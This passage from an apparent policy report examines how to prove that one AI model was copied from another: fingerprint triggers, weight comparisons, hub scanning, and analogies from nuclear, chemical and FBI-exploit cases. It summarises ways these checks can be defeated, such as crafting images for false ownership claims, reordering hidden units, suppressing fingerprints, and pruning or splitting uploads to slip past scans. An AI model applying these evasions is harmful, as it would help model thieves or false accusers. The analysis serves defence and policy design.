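Dorn could still cheat by preparing a false reference in advance. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023). They made small changes to 100 images until several models they had trained all mislabelled them. Such images often fool other models too. The false accuser commits to the images and waits for a rival to launch a model. When the rival's model makes the same mistakes, the accuser presents the images as proof of copying, and the commitment has a valid date.

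In a test of a false ownership claim against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, 68.4% of the altered images produced the answer the accuser needed, above the 42.4% that would have been a reasonable threshold for one of the ownership schemes. Making the images took less than 20 minutes once the researchers had trained their models. The trick also worked on another benchmark, even though the accuser's model was less accurate than the victim's (75% against 86%).

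Easy test inputs can also support a false claim of copying. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made images so easy that independent models all labelled them correctly with great confidence. On one measure, this cut the distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. The language-model equivalent would be a list of prompts with obvious continuations. Shao and colleagues propose requiring the answers to match a signature that the developer fixed in advance. No false claim succeeded against this requirement in their experiments.

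The judge can defend against both tricks by giving the accuser's questions to models that are known to be independent. If those models also match, the accusation fails. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser could study the judge's models and design questions that don't produce matches with them, so the judge should limit the number of disputes or charge for them. It would be simpler for the commitment to cover only the weights and for the judge to choose the questions once a dispute begins. Comparing weights involves no questions, so neither trick applies.

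A company can cheat by registering many references, just as it can by trying many tests. If Dorn commits to 100 unrelated models and the false positive rate is 1%, the chance that at least one matches Lind's model is about 63%. A registry should therefore number each company's entries and show the judge all of them.

A date also shows only that someone had the file by then, not that they made it. If a thief took Calder-1 in March and registered it before Calder did, Calder would have the later date. Calder can protect itself by committing to checkpoints throughout training, since a thief who has only the final weights would lack the earlier checkpoints. The dates matter because, according to Liu and colleagues, other researchers have forged training records for less than the cost of training. Honest developers like Lind need dated records too, or they may be unable to show their model is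 older than an accuser's.

### Laboratories that test other people's samples

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wipe surfaces at nuclear sites with cloths to collect tiny particles. The IAEA relabels each sample to hide which country and site it came from, then sends it to laboratories in member states, including Russia and the United States. It also sends quality-control samples that the laboratories can't tell from the real ones.

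The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) divides samples on site. Its *Sampling and Analysis LAB* explains that samples needing outside analysis go to at least two independent laboratories, and slides by Atas show control and blank samples alongside the real one. A blank contains none of the chemical in question, so a laboratory that detects the chemical in it has made an error.

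OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* says that, for designation, laboratories need accreditation and must pass regular proficiency tests, which cover chain of custody as well as chemistry. Forensic's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes an annual test in which laboratories have 15 days to identify suspicious compounds in six samples. To stay certified, they need at least two A grades and one B over three years. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) says the conditions come from decisions member states made at their first conference, in May 1997. The member states therefore agreed on who could test before they had a particular result to dispute.

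Lineage laboratories could use the same system. An organiser could regularly send each laboratory a set of coded models whose origins it knows, and withdraw approval from laboratories that made too many mistakes. Splitting the sample would be easier than in chemistry, because every copy of a file is identical and two laboratories can compare hashes to confirm that they received the same one. Testing a chatbot is harder, because its owner can change it between the two tests. Inspectors could record one set of replies and give it to both laboratories, though neither could then ask further questions.

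Each laboratory that received a copy of the reference model, Calder-1, would be another place it could be stolen from. Laboratories should therefore either receive only a fingerprint of Calder-1 or send their staff to the vault.

National nuclear forensics libraries offer another way to limit copying. A country keeps its own records of the composition of the nuclear material it makes or holds. When police elsewhere seize material, their government can ask whether it matches, and the country can answer without opening its library. A developer or institute could answer questions about a suspect model in the same way. However, the government asking has to trust the reply, and a country embarrassed by a leak may deny a match. Registered commitments would make a false denial riskier, because a later inquiry could demand the reference and check it against the hash.

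### What the US early-access framework would supply

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to work with AI developers on a voluntary framework for giving the government access to some models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners.

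The government finalised the framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but the text was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does prevent this, a second laboratory abroad could not check an American finding.

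The framework would help a registry by identifying models worth registering. The order also requires terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which a registry would need. If the developer agreed, officials could record a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts during the 30 days and store them as a dated fingerprint.

The order does not mention weights, so developers could meet its terms by letting officials query a model that stays on their own servers. It also doesn't provide for a registry, or for the government to keep anything after the test. A developer can decline to take part, and the order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The hacking assessment could leave out a model that is dangerous for other reasons.

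The access period is also tied to a planned release, so a model kept for internal use might never enter the process, and a thief could take any model's weights months before the 30 days begin. To close this gap, developers would need to register a hash as soon as training ends. A hash reveals nothing about the model, so the government could ask for one without asking for the weights.

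## Should the test be kept secret or disclosed to prove a violation?

If Calder accuses Harbour's makers but keeps its test secret, neither they nor the public can check whether the test is sound. But if it discloses the test, the next thief can learn how to defeat it. Disclosure does little to weaken comparisons of weights, but planted triggers can't be reused once disclosed, and Calder can permanently lose an intelligence source.

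### What disclosure costs

Researchers have already published the main ways of comparing weights, so a thief can study them before any dispute begins. He can learn, for example, that reordering the hidden units defeats the independence test, and Calder couldn't prevent that by keeping the test secret in court. The only secret Calder has to protect here is its reference model, which can stay in a vault during the test.

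A tester who has only Harbour's replies has to rely on prompts, which the thief can block once he knows them. *DistDNA* (2026), which describes a way to recognise models from their text replies, recommends protecting the prompts where they would expose a company's private information and giving anyone accused on such evidence a way to contest it. These recommendations conflict, because Harbour's makers can hardly contest answers to prompts they have never seen.

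Disclosure weakens planted triggers most. Anyone who learns a trigger can remove or forge it, as *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) points out. A forger could plant Calder's trigger in an unrelated model and present that model as stolen.

If the government reveals intelligence to prove one violation, it can lose the source of that intelligence. Suppose Calder's government learned of the theft by reading messages between the buyer and a middleman. If prosecutors quoted one message in court, both would change how they communicate, and the government would lose everything else it was learning from them. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that fear of such losses often stops governments from revealing what they know about other countries' violations.

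### Planting thousands of fingerprints

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that proving ownership with a planted fingerprint can reveal it, and other companies running copies of the model can then block it. They assume that, in the worst case, a fingerprint is useless after a single test, so an owner who expects several disputes needs a large supply.

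Nasery and colleagues make each fingerprint a question paired with a one-token answer. The questions read like ordinary ones, so a company running a stolen copy can't easily pick them out. If the answers are random words, the model has to learn absurd replies to normal questions, and its general performance drops as the number of fingerprints grows. Nasery and colleagues instead rank the model's possible next tokens from most to least likely, skip those that together make up the first 80% of the probability, and choose at random among the next three. The resulting answers are sensible but uncommon. Before the fingerprints were planted, the model gave these answers with an average probability of 1.4%.

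"Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models" describes a method that planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 times as many as earlier methods allowed, with little loss on standard tests. These fingerprints also survived ordinary fine-tuning better than earlier ones.

The random choice among three answers limits false accusations too. Whatever an unrelated model replies, its makers can't know which of the three the owner picked, so on average it matches no more than one time in three. If a tester asks M questions and requires m matches, the chance that an unrelated model passes is at most

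exp(−(2/M) (m − M/3)²)

Requiring more matches lowers this chance but causes the test to miss more copies in which fine-tuning has erased some fingerprints. With a larger M, the tester can reduce both errors.

But secrecy doesn't guarantee that these fingerprints work. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that an attacker could suppress them completely while reducing the model's quality by less than 5%.

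A large supply also makes it practical to give each partner's copy a different set of marks, so disclosing one set leaves the others working. Partners could compare their copies to find the differences, but Nasery and colleagues found that larger sets make this collusion harder.

### Opening 20 triggers out of 1,000

Suppose Calder planted 1,000 triggers of this kind in Calder-1 before sharing it with anyone, and registered dated commitments to them. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) describes how an owner can either hash one secret key that generates all the triggers or commit to each trigger separately. Calder should commit to each separately, because revealing the key would expose all 1,000 at once.

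When Calder accuses Harbour's makers, the judge picks 20 of the 1,000 numbers at random. Calder opens those 20 commitments to the judge, who asks Harbour the questions before showing them to its makers. Harbour gives the predicted answer to 15 of them.

If an unrelated model gives each predicted answer with probability q, the chance that it matches at least 15 is

P = Σ C(20, i) qⁱ (1 − q)²⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 15 to 20

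where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of 20. With q at 1.4%, P is about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. A sceptical judge might object that 1.4% describes Calder's own model before planting, and that other models could give the answers more often. Even at the worst case of one in three, P is about 0.00017, or 1 in 6,000. Trying the 20 questions on independent models would give a better estimate of q and cost Calder nothing extra, since it has already given up those triggers.

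The judge has to draw the triggers, because Calder could cheat if it chose them. It could secretly ask Harbour all 1,000 questions and then open the ones that matched. An unrelated model with q at 1.4% would match about 14 by luck, and 15 or more about 43% of the time. Calder could open 15 lucky matches and five failures and present the same result of 15 out of 20.

The number of matches to require depends on how many triggers survive in a real copy. Suppose fine-tuning has erased 40% of them.

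| Matches required out of 20 | Chance that an unrelated model passes, q = 1.4% | Chance that an unrelated model passes, q = 1/3 | Chance of missing the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 34% | 2% |
| 12 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.3% | 40% |
| 15 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.02% | 87% |

A judge who accepts 1.4% should require only eight matches. A judge who insists on the worst case can't keep both error rates low with only 20 triggers. Opening 100 triggers and requiring 50 matches would miss about 2% of such copies, and an unrelated model would pass less than 0.4% of the time even in the worst case. But Calder's 1,000 triggers would last for ten disputes instead of 50. A supply of 24,576 would last for 245 disputes, which makes the stricter standard practical.

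### The Playpen prosecutions

The United States has already faced this choice with a secret investigative tool. In February 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a website for sharing child sexual abuse images, and ran it for two weeks. Visitors used Tor, a network that hides their internet addresses, so the FBI used code it called a network investigative technique. One part, the exploit, broke into a visitor's browser, and another, the payload, sent the FBI details that identified the computer.

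Prosecutors brought at least 137 cases. One defendant, Jay Michaud, asked to see all of the code. The government gave him the payload and offered a record of the data the payload had sent, but refused to hand over the exploit. In the US Attorney's Office's *Government's Consolidated Response to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2016), prosecutors argued that he already had everything he needed to check the result. They also asked to explain the need for secrecy to the judge alone, saying that telling even Michaud's lawyer the reasons would be nearly as harmful as disclosing the code.

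Judge Robert Bryan heard the government's reasons in private and accepted them, but he still thought Michaud needed the code to defend himself. In May 2016 he held that Michaud had a right to review the code and that the government did not have to produce it (Owsley, 2017, *Network investigative source code and due process*). He then excluded the evidence from the technique and everything agents had found by relying on it. Prosecutors had proposed excluding only the technique's own data, which would have left them the images found on Michaud's devices. In March 2017 they asked to drop the case, saying "Disclosure is not currently an option" (quoted in TechCentral.ie, 2017, *US DoJ drops child porn case to avoid disclosing Tor exploit*).

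In *A Judicial Framework for Evaluating Network Investigative Techniques*, Hennessey and Weaver (2016) argue that Bryan was wrong. An exploit can share code with military and intelligence tools, they point out, so exposing it could damage much more than one investigation. They also argue that a defendant can check the result without seeing the exploit, by comparing the details the payload reported with the computer that agents later seized. In their view, defendants were asking for the exploit because they knew the government would rather drop the charges than reveal it.

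Bryan answered that a defendant is "not required to accept the government’s assurances" that the code would not help him, as quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Says Defendant Has Right To Examine FBI's Hacking Tool* (2016). EFF, a digital rights group, gives an example of how it might help. If the exploit worked only on Windows, a defendant who used only a Mac could argue that the FBI had the wrong person, but he would have to see the code to know he could argue this. EFF adds that the government should not use a tool in ordinary prosecutions if it needs to keep the tool secret.

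Harbour's makers would have a stronger claim to see the triggers than Michaud had to see the exploit. In Michaud's case, agents could compare the payload's report with a physical computer, but a trigger match is weak evidence if unrelated models often give the same answers. If Calder had taken its questions from a public quiz that many developers train on, the matches would mean little, and only someone who had seen the questions could notice the problem. Hennessey and Weaver's argument is stronger when investigators can also compare weights, because the accused can then challenge the finding without seeing the triggers.

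American courts have handled measuring devices in a similar way. Owsley describes cases in Minnesota in which drivers accused of drunk driving asked for the breathalyser's source code. Some courts granted the request only when the driver explained why the code mattered to the defence, for instance through an expert's statement. A rule like this would let Harbour's makers see the opened triggers without giving every accused company a reason to demand everything.

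Secrecy did limited damage to the Playpen prosecutions. According to Owsley, most of the defendants were convicted of something, and many never raised the issue. Farivar (2017), in *To keep Tor hack source code secret, DOJ dismisses child porn case*, reports that Michaud's case, which the government dropped to keep its tool secret, was only the second that prosecutors had asked to dismiss out of nearly 200.

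But Bryan's order also excluded evidence that the technique had led to indirectly. If agents used secret triggers to get a warrant for the offices of Harbour's makers and then refused to disclose the triggers, a court might exclude the training logs found there. Disclosing 20 triggers to support the warrant would reduce that risk and leave 980 in reserve.

The government could also wait. The court dismissed Michaud's case without prejudice, so prosecutors could bring it again within five years. In Stanford CIS's *The Feds Would Rather Drop a Child Porn Case Than Give Up*, the lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn suggests they might be waiting for the technique to become public or stop working. Waiting works better for AI models than for browser exploits, because Calder loses little by revealing the triggers of a model it has already replaced. But Harbour's makers could keep using the weights in the meantime.

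The government could also stay out of court. RAND's *The Future of Cyber Investigations at the FBI Is Unclear* (2016) suggested that Bryan's ruling might affect how far the FBI emphasises intelligence gathering over law enforcement. A government with a secret lineage test might prefer measures such as the Entity List, which require it to disclose much less of its evidence. Nobody outside the government would then check the test, and the public would have to trust the finding, as it had to with the unpublished evidence on Kimi K3.

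### Letting someone else check the test

Hennessey and Weaver suggest a compromise for cases where a defendant claims that the FBI lied about its code. An expert acceptable to both sides would examine the exploit under secure conditions and report whether the FBI had told the truth. An expert in Harbour's case could inspect all 1,000 triggers, check how Calder chose them and try them on independent models. But a neutral expert answers the questions he is given and, unlike a defence lawyer, does not look for new ones. Harbour's makers should therefore be able to submit their own questions.

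Closed hearings have limited value. In Michaud's case, the judge concluded after a private session that the secret was worth keeping, but the evidence still could not be used. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sometimes lets American judges replace classified documents with summaries. A summary of a trigger test could give the number of triggers, how they were chosen and the results on independent models, without revealing the questions. Even under that law, as Hennessey and Weaver note, the judge has to decide how much the defendant needs the secret itself.

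Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way to check a test without trusting an expert. Such a proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *ZKROWNN* (2023) applies this to planted marks in neural networks. The test is first converted into a fixed series of arithmetic steps, and a one-time setup produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them. In a dispute, Calder would apply these steps to Harbour's weights and its own secret trigger, then publish a short proof. Anyone with the checking key could confirm that the trigger produced the mark without learning the trigger.

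Calder would need Harbour's weights to make the proof, so the method doesn't help if Harbour is available only as a chatbot. *ZKROWNN* also assumes that the accuser follows the procedure honestly, which Harbour's makers would dispute. The proof would therefore also have to show that the trigger matches a commitment made before Harbour existed and that the trigger fails on independent models.

Proofs might suit weight comparisons better. Thakur and Khoury's score needs little more than multiplication and addition, so Calder could in principle prove that its registered weights give a certain score against Harbour's without showing its own weights to anyone. For a frontier model, generating the proof would take far more computing than the comparison, but Calder would need to do it only once per dispute.

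### Using intelligence without revealing it

Cryptographic proofs can't protect an informant or an intercepted message, but governments can use intelligence to decide where to look for other evidence that could prove the case. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) argues that intelligence agencies and international inspectors need each other for this. Agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while inspectors can visit sites because countries accept them as legitimate.

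Governments share more intelligence when they trust inspectors to keep it secret. Carnegie and Carson studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The drawback is that governments that supply tips gain influence over whom the inspectors investigate.

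Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* describes how war crimes investigators in the former Yugoslavia often needed national intelligence agencies to locate mass graves. Once they had a location, investigators could excavate the grave and show what it contained without explaining how they had found it. Similarly, an intercepted message could lead inspectors to Harbour's servers. If the inspectors obtained the weights, two laboratories could compare them with Calder-1 using a published method, and nobody would need to disclose the message.

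## Could model hubs and cloud providers screen for derivatives?

Intelligence can lead investigators to a single suspect, but they will never get a tip about most copies. Model hubs and cloud providers could look for derivatives without one because they already store the files. A hub could scan all its public models fairly cheaply, but the scan would produce far more false alarms than real finds unless a second test followed, and it would miss any stolen copy kept off the hub.

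### What each party can see

A hub such as Hugging Face holds the files its users upload. Anyone can download and test a public model, but the hub can also access private repositories.

A cloud provider rents out storage and computers, so Harbour's weights might sit on its disks as one large file among many. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at such files except to run the service or obey the law, and customers can encrypt them. Cloud companies also promise confidentiality when they serve models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, quotes Amazon's cloud business as guaranteeing that "users’ inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". That promise covers conversations and does not mention stored weights.

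A model-serving platform runs the weights itself and sells the output, so it knows exactly which file it is running, who is sending requests, and what they ask. CNAS notes that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Calder would therefore have to rely on such platforms to search for copies of Calder-1, and they have less reason to do so because they earn money from offering as many models as possible. Routing services such as OpenRouter pass requests to other companies' models and hold no weights to compare.

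### Scanning a hub

To find derivatives of one controlled model, a hub needs to compare each upload only with that model, so screening two million models takes two million comparisons.

Each comparison can also require little data. The tool that Bin Adil and Aamir built reads 100–300 MB of a 7-billion-weight model instead of the full 15 GB or so. It takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large table of weights. The blocks' positions depend only on the table's size and its place in the model, so the tool samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape. It read 149 MB of a quantized copy of Mistral 7B and found a similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 with an unrelated model.

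The tool takes about two minutes per model, so 100 ordinary computers could cover two million models in four weeks. A compressed fingerprint is about 1.5 MB, so fingerprints for the whole hub would take up about 3 TB. The hub could keep these fingerprints and check them again whenever a developer registered a new controlled model. Calder would need to supply only a fingerprint of Calder-1, so the hub would never hold that model's weights.

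Cisco released a similar free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, in 2026. Its compare mode scores the similarity of two models, and its scan mode checks one model against a database of known models. The kit first compares the files that describe each model's architecture. If these are inconclusive, it combines five signals from the weights, which Cisco describes in its announcement.

| Signal | What the kit compares | How it could mislead |
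|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How closely selected tokens' vectors resemble one another within each model | Models trained on similar text may learn similar relations between words |
| Embedding norm distribution | The spread of the lengths of those vectors | Word frequencies in the training text affect it |
| Norm layer fingerprint | Cosine similarity of the normalization weights | Unrelated models can score high |
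| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer | A shared training recipe could produce the same pattern |
| Weight-value cosine | A sample of weights from matching layers | Reordering the hidden units would defeat a direct comparison |

The third signal is the kind of measurement behind the false accusation against Upstage, and the fourth resembles the inconclusive statistic in the Pangu dispute. Cisco reduces the risk of relying on either by averaging all five signals. But when the kit can't compute a signal, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that signal out and gives the others more weight. If the signals had equal weights and the four available ones averaged 0.8, the kit would report 0.8, which is above the 0.70 threshold Cisco used in its benchmark. If the missing signal would have been 0, the average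 of all five would be 0.64, below the threshold. Bin Adil and Aamir instead fill a gap with the average score of unrelated models, which pulls the result towards "unrelated".

According to the documentation of Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, the first stage reports a "Confirmed Match" if the architecture files are similar enough, without comparing the weights. Yet Cisco rejects similar architecture as evidence in its own definition of provenance. A hub looking for stolen weights should always compare the weights.

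Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. The kit caught every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy, including those that another organisation had renamed. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports overall recall of 94.6% and precision of 98.1%, which implies that the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. Cisco blames the four errors on extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4. Such changes could explain the missed pairs but not the false match.

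The kit comes with a database of about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. Cisco built it from public weights, so it can't recognise derivatives of an unreleased model like Calder-1. Cisco says on the database's Hugging Face page that new or rare architectures may find no match, and asks users not to treat the scores as legal proof. A hub can run the kit with its own database, so Calder could have its model added privately.

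### False alarms among two million models

Suppose a hub holds two million models, of which 200 derive from Calder-1. The scan catches 95% of derivatives and wrongly flags 0.1% of unrelated models:

true hits = 0.95 × 200 = 190

false alarms = 0.001 × 1,999,800 ≈ 2,000

Only about 9% of the alarms would be correct. The same error rates gave 91% in the earlier example of a regulator with 10,000 suspects, because one in 100 of those models was a derivative, compared with one in 10,000 here. If the hub also searched for nine other controlled models, it could expect about 20,000 false alarms.

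Published tests don't yet support even the 0.1% false positive rate. Cisco's test had one false match in 56, a rate of 1.8%, which would produce about 36,000 false alarms. Bin Adil and Aamir had none in 107, but their true rate could still be almost 3%. For 90% of alarms to be correct, a single test would need a false positive rate of about one in 95,000. Establishing that rate by counting errors would require testing nearly 300,000 unrelated pairs.

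The benchmarks may be harder than screening a real hub, since both teams deliberately included difficult pairs. Most uploads look nothing like Calder-1, and a scan can dismiss many of them by size alone. If only 5,000 models on the hub were large enough to be plausible copies, a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce about five false alarms. However, a thief could get past a size filter by pruning the model heavily or uploading it in pieces.

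Hubs could also narrow the search by scanning the most popular models first. theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads, which would be about 44,000 of the 2.96 million repositories in August 2026. Scanning those would cover most use of the hub, but it would miss a copy uploaded for a few accomplices.

### Publisher and country

Cisco reports that a model's publisher and country don't reliably predict its technical lineage, based on tests it ran with VAIL, which identifies models by how they behave. A hub that scanned only models from certain companies or countries could therefore miss derivatives.

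The researchers used NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents whether it built each one on weights from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or its own models. For each Nemotron model, they listed the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. To measure similarity, Cisco compared weights and VAIL compared behaviour.

| Method | Models in the catalogue | Qwen's share of the catalogue | Qwen's share of the nearest neighbours of Qwen-based Nemotron models | Ratio |
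|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, weights | 184 | 12.0% | 20.9% | 1.74 |
| VAIL, behaviour | 1,159 | 14.9% | 28.1% | 1.89 |

Both methods also ranked the three groups in the same order, with the Qwen-based models closest to Qwen and the Llama-based ones furthest from it. Google's and Meta's models had no comparable excess of Qwen neighbours.

An American company had therefore published models that partly descend from Chinese ones, and the traces survived its further training. However, the result applies to groups of models. Under both methods, more than 70% of the nearest neighbours were not Qwen models, so a hub couldn't use such a list to identify an individual model's parent. Cisco itself says that similarity is not causal proof. A hub that scanned only Chinese publishers would also miss a derivative of Calder-1 that an American or Brazilian company had released under its own name.

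### What a second test would have to achieve

Because the first test would narrow two million models to 2,190 alarms, the hub could compare complete sets of weights in a second test. Suppose the second test keeps 95% of the real derivatives and wrongly passes 1% of the false alarms. About 180 derivatives and 20 false alarms would remain, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be correct. To reach 99%, the second test would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

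This arithmetic assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 false alarms come from models that share a public ancestor with Calder-1. Any second test for shared ancestry would also flag all 300, because they are related, and only about 36% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

The independence test has the same limit. At a threshold of one in 100,000, it would produce only about 20 false alarms across two million unrelated models of a suitable design, but it would still flag those 300 relatives.

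The second test therefore has to determine how the two models are related. *Witness Overlap* treats this as a separate stage, after an examiner has established that the models belong to one family. It describes an earlier method, MoTHer, that builds a family tree from the distances between models' weights. MoTHer then uses the kurtosis of the weights, a measure of how many extreme values they contain, to identify the parent, because kurtosis tends to move in one direction as training continues.

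When two related candidates come out almost equally likely, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie. A hub should do the same and pass the case to a person.

### How companies match illegal images

Companies already screen uploads on a huge scale for known images of child sexual abuse. Since 2009 many have used PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College. It converts each image into a short code, or hash, that barely changes when somebody resizes the picture, then compares the hash with those of images that investigators have identified. CNAS describes a similar arrangement for terrorist material, in which members of an industry forum share hashes so that each company can quickly remove what another has found.

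Systems that match uploads against known abusive images are a good model for sharing fingerprints, since a hub can recognise a controlled item without holding it. But images are easier to screen than model weights for three reasons. A person who checks a flagged image can see at once whether the match is right, whereas nobody can confirm a lineage match by looking at the weights. An abusive image is illegal whoever has it, while a derivative may belong to a licensed partner. Fine-tuning is also meant to change the model, whereas someone who resizes a picture usually isn't trying to turn it into a different one.

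American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse images when they find them, but does not require them to search. A government could treat model weights the same way. Companies might then choose not to scan so that they would have nothing to report, just as a developer with a reporting duty might avoid testing suspicious models.

### Customers, chips and chokepoints

The United States has lately put more effort into controlling access to computing power than into controlling weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total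 processing performance, the government's measure of chip power, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. It applies to the combined total across linked data centres and includes customers whose parent company is based in those places. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on shipping the chips.

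The rule gives data centres a reason to identify their customers, but not to check what models they run. It also formally removed the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights. A server with eight H100 chips uses about 1% of the limit, so Harbour's makers could serve a fair number of customers from a few servers while staying well below the limit.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, but the proposal never took effect. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* added a narrower requirement for certain chips sold to China. One condition is that the recipient conduct "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

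Identity checks can't reveal a derivative, but they would help after a match because the platform would know whom to ask about the file. CNAS also wants companies to look more closely at new intermediaries that share staff, infrastructure or payment channels with a sanctioned one, which would make it harder for a firm to return under a new name.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on published weights can work only at the right chokepoints. A large hub is a chokepoint for people who want to find and download a model easily, and a serving platform is a chokepoint for people who lack the hardware to run one. Neither is a chokepoint for a ministry that has its own servers and a copy of the weights.

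Governments could also make hosts legally responsible for the models they offer. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a reported plan to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and an industry letter opposing it. Lineage would matter under such a rule because someone would have to decide whether a Nemotron model built on Qwen counts as Chinese. Hosts would probably drop models of uncertain lineage instead of testing them.

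### Who escapes, and who pays

Many of the derivatives a scan would find are lawful. Export rules have tended to exempt published weights, and developers build on them constantly. Constellation Research reports 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face, with 180–210 more added each day. Scanning makes sense only for the few models that are subject to government controls and have not been lawfully published.

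A thief can also avoid the hub by using a foreign one, sharing the files directly or running the model on his own machines. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any business can download and run, the day after the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models. GLM-5.2 was a lawful rival, not a copy, but its release shows how quickly users can find a substitute for a restricted model.

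Scanning would still catch some people. In 2024, an anonymous user publicly posted Mistral's internal model on Hugging Face. If Mistral had supplied a fingerprint, the hub could have blocked the upload, although it would have needed a second test to distinguish the model from other derivatives of Llama 2. Scanning may also detect attempts to disguise a copy. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change a weight table's singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns. If two models match on these values but not on a direct comparison, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports an anomaly.

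Private storage is harder to screen, because a cloud provider that opened customers' files to look for Harbour would break the promise of privacy that persuades companies to store their own models there. Apple faced this objection when it announced in 2021 that it would match photos on people's phones against known child abuse images. It planned to examine an account only after about 30 matches, but still abandoned the plan in 2022.

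A provider that found a copy might not be free to tell Calder. CNAS notes that the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, limits what providers may disclose about their customers, and that its effect on sharing warnings across the industry is unsettled. Serving platforms are a better place to start screening because they already load the weights. As they do, they could compute a fingerprint and check it against a list of controlled models without reading any conversations. For ordinary storage, a court-ordered search of one customer would damage trust less than scanning everyone.

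False alarms would mostly hurt small developers. If a hub froze every model it flagged in the example above, it would block about 2,000 innocent uploads to stop 190 derivatives. A better first step is to ask uploaders which model they started from. Most leave the field for this blank, and Bin Adil and Aamir never treat a blank as suspicious. They flag a model only if its stated parent conflicts with strong evidence from the weights. A hub could also set a deadline for answering, and freeze the file only if the second test contradicts the answer.

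Even a correct match may lead to someone who did nothing wrong. A student might download Harbour, fine-tune it for medical questions and truthfully name it as the parent, without knowing that Harbour was made from a copy of Calder-1. The hub would have to remove the student's model if the law forbids derivatives, but the student's naming of Harbour would bring investigators one step closer to the person who copied Calder-1.

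## How would lineage tests work in checks on licensed exports?

When a government licenses an export of model weights, it knows who received them, where they are and what the recipient promised to do with them. Officials can visit the site and test the model instead of searching for copies among millions of uploads. American officials already make such visits, called end-use checks, for chips and other goods, but they have no programme for weights, so the model check described below is hypothetical.

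### How end-use checks work now

The Bureau of Industry and Security makes two kinds of check. A pre-licence check finds out whether a buyer is genuine before the Bureau decides on an application. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits the buyer after the goods arrive to see whether they are there and being used as agreed. Specialists use shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports to choose risky shipments for these visits. The Bureau's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven officers' posts abroad, including two in Beijing and one each in Hong Kong, Dubai and Singapore.

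The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the total. If all eleven posts were filled, each officer averaged roughly 147 checks, or nearly three a week.

These checks cover a tiny share of exports. Between 2020 and 2024 the Bureau selected 642 of 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment verification. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that 23 of the 642 verifications never took place. Another 76 stayed open past their deadlines, half of them for more than a year. Managers learned of this only from the auditors.

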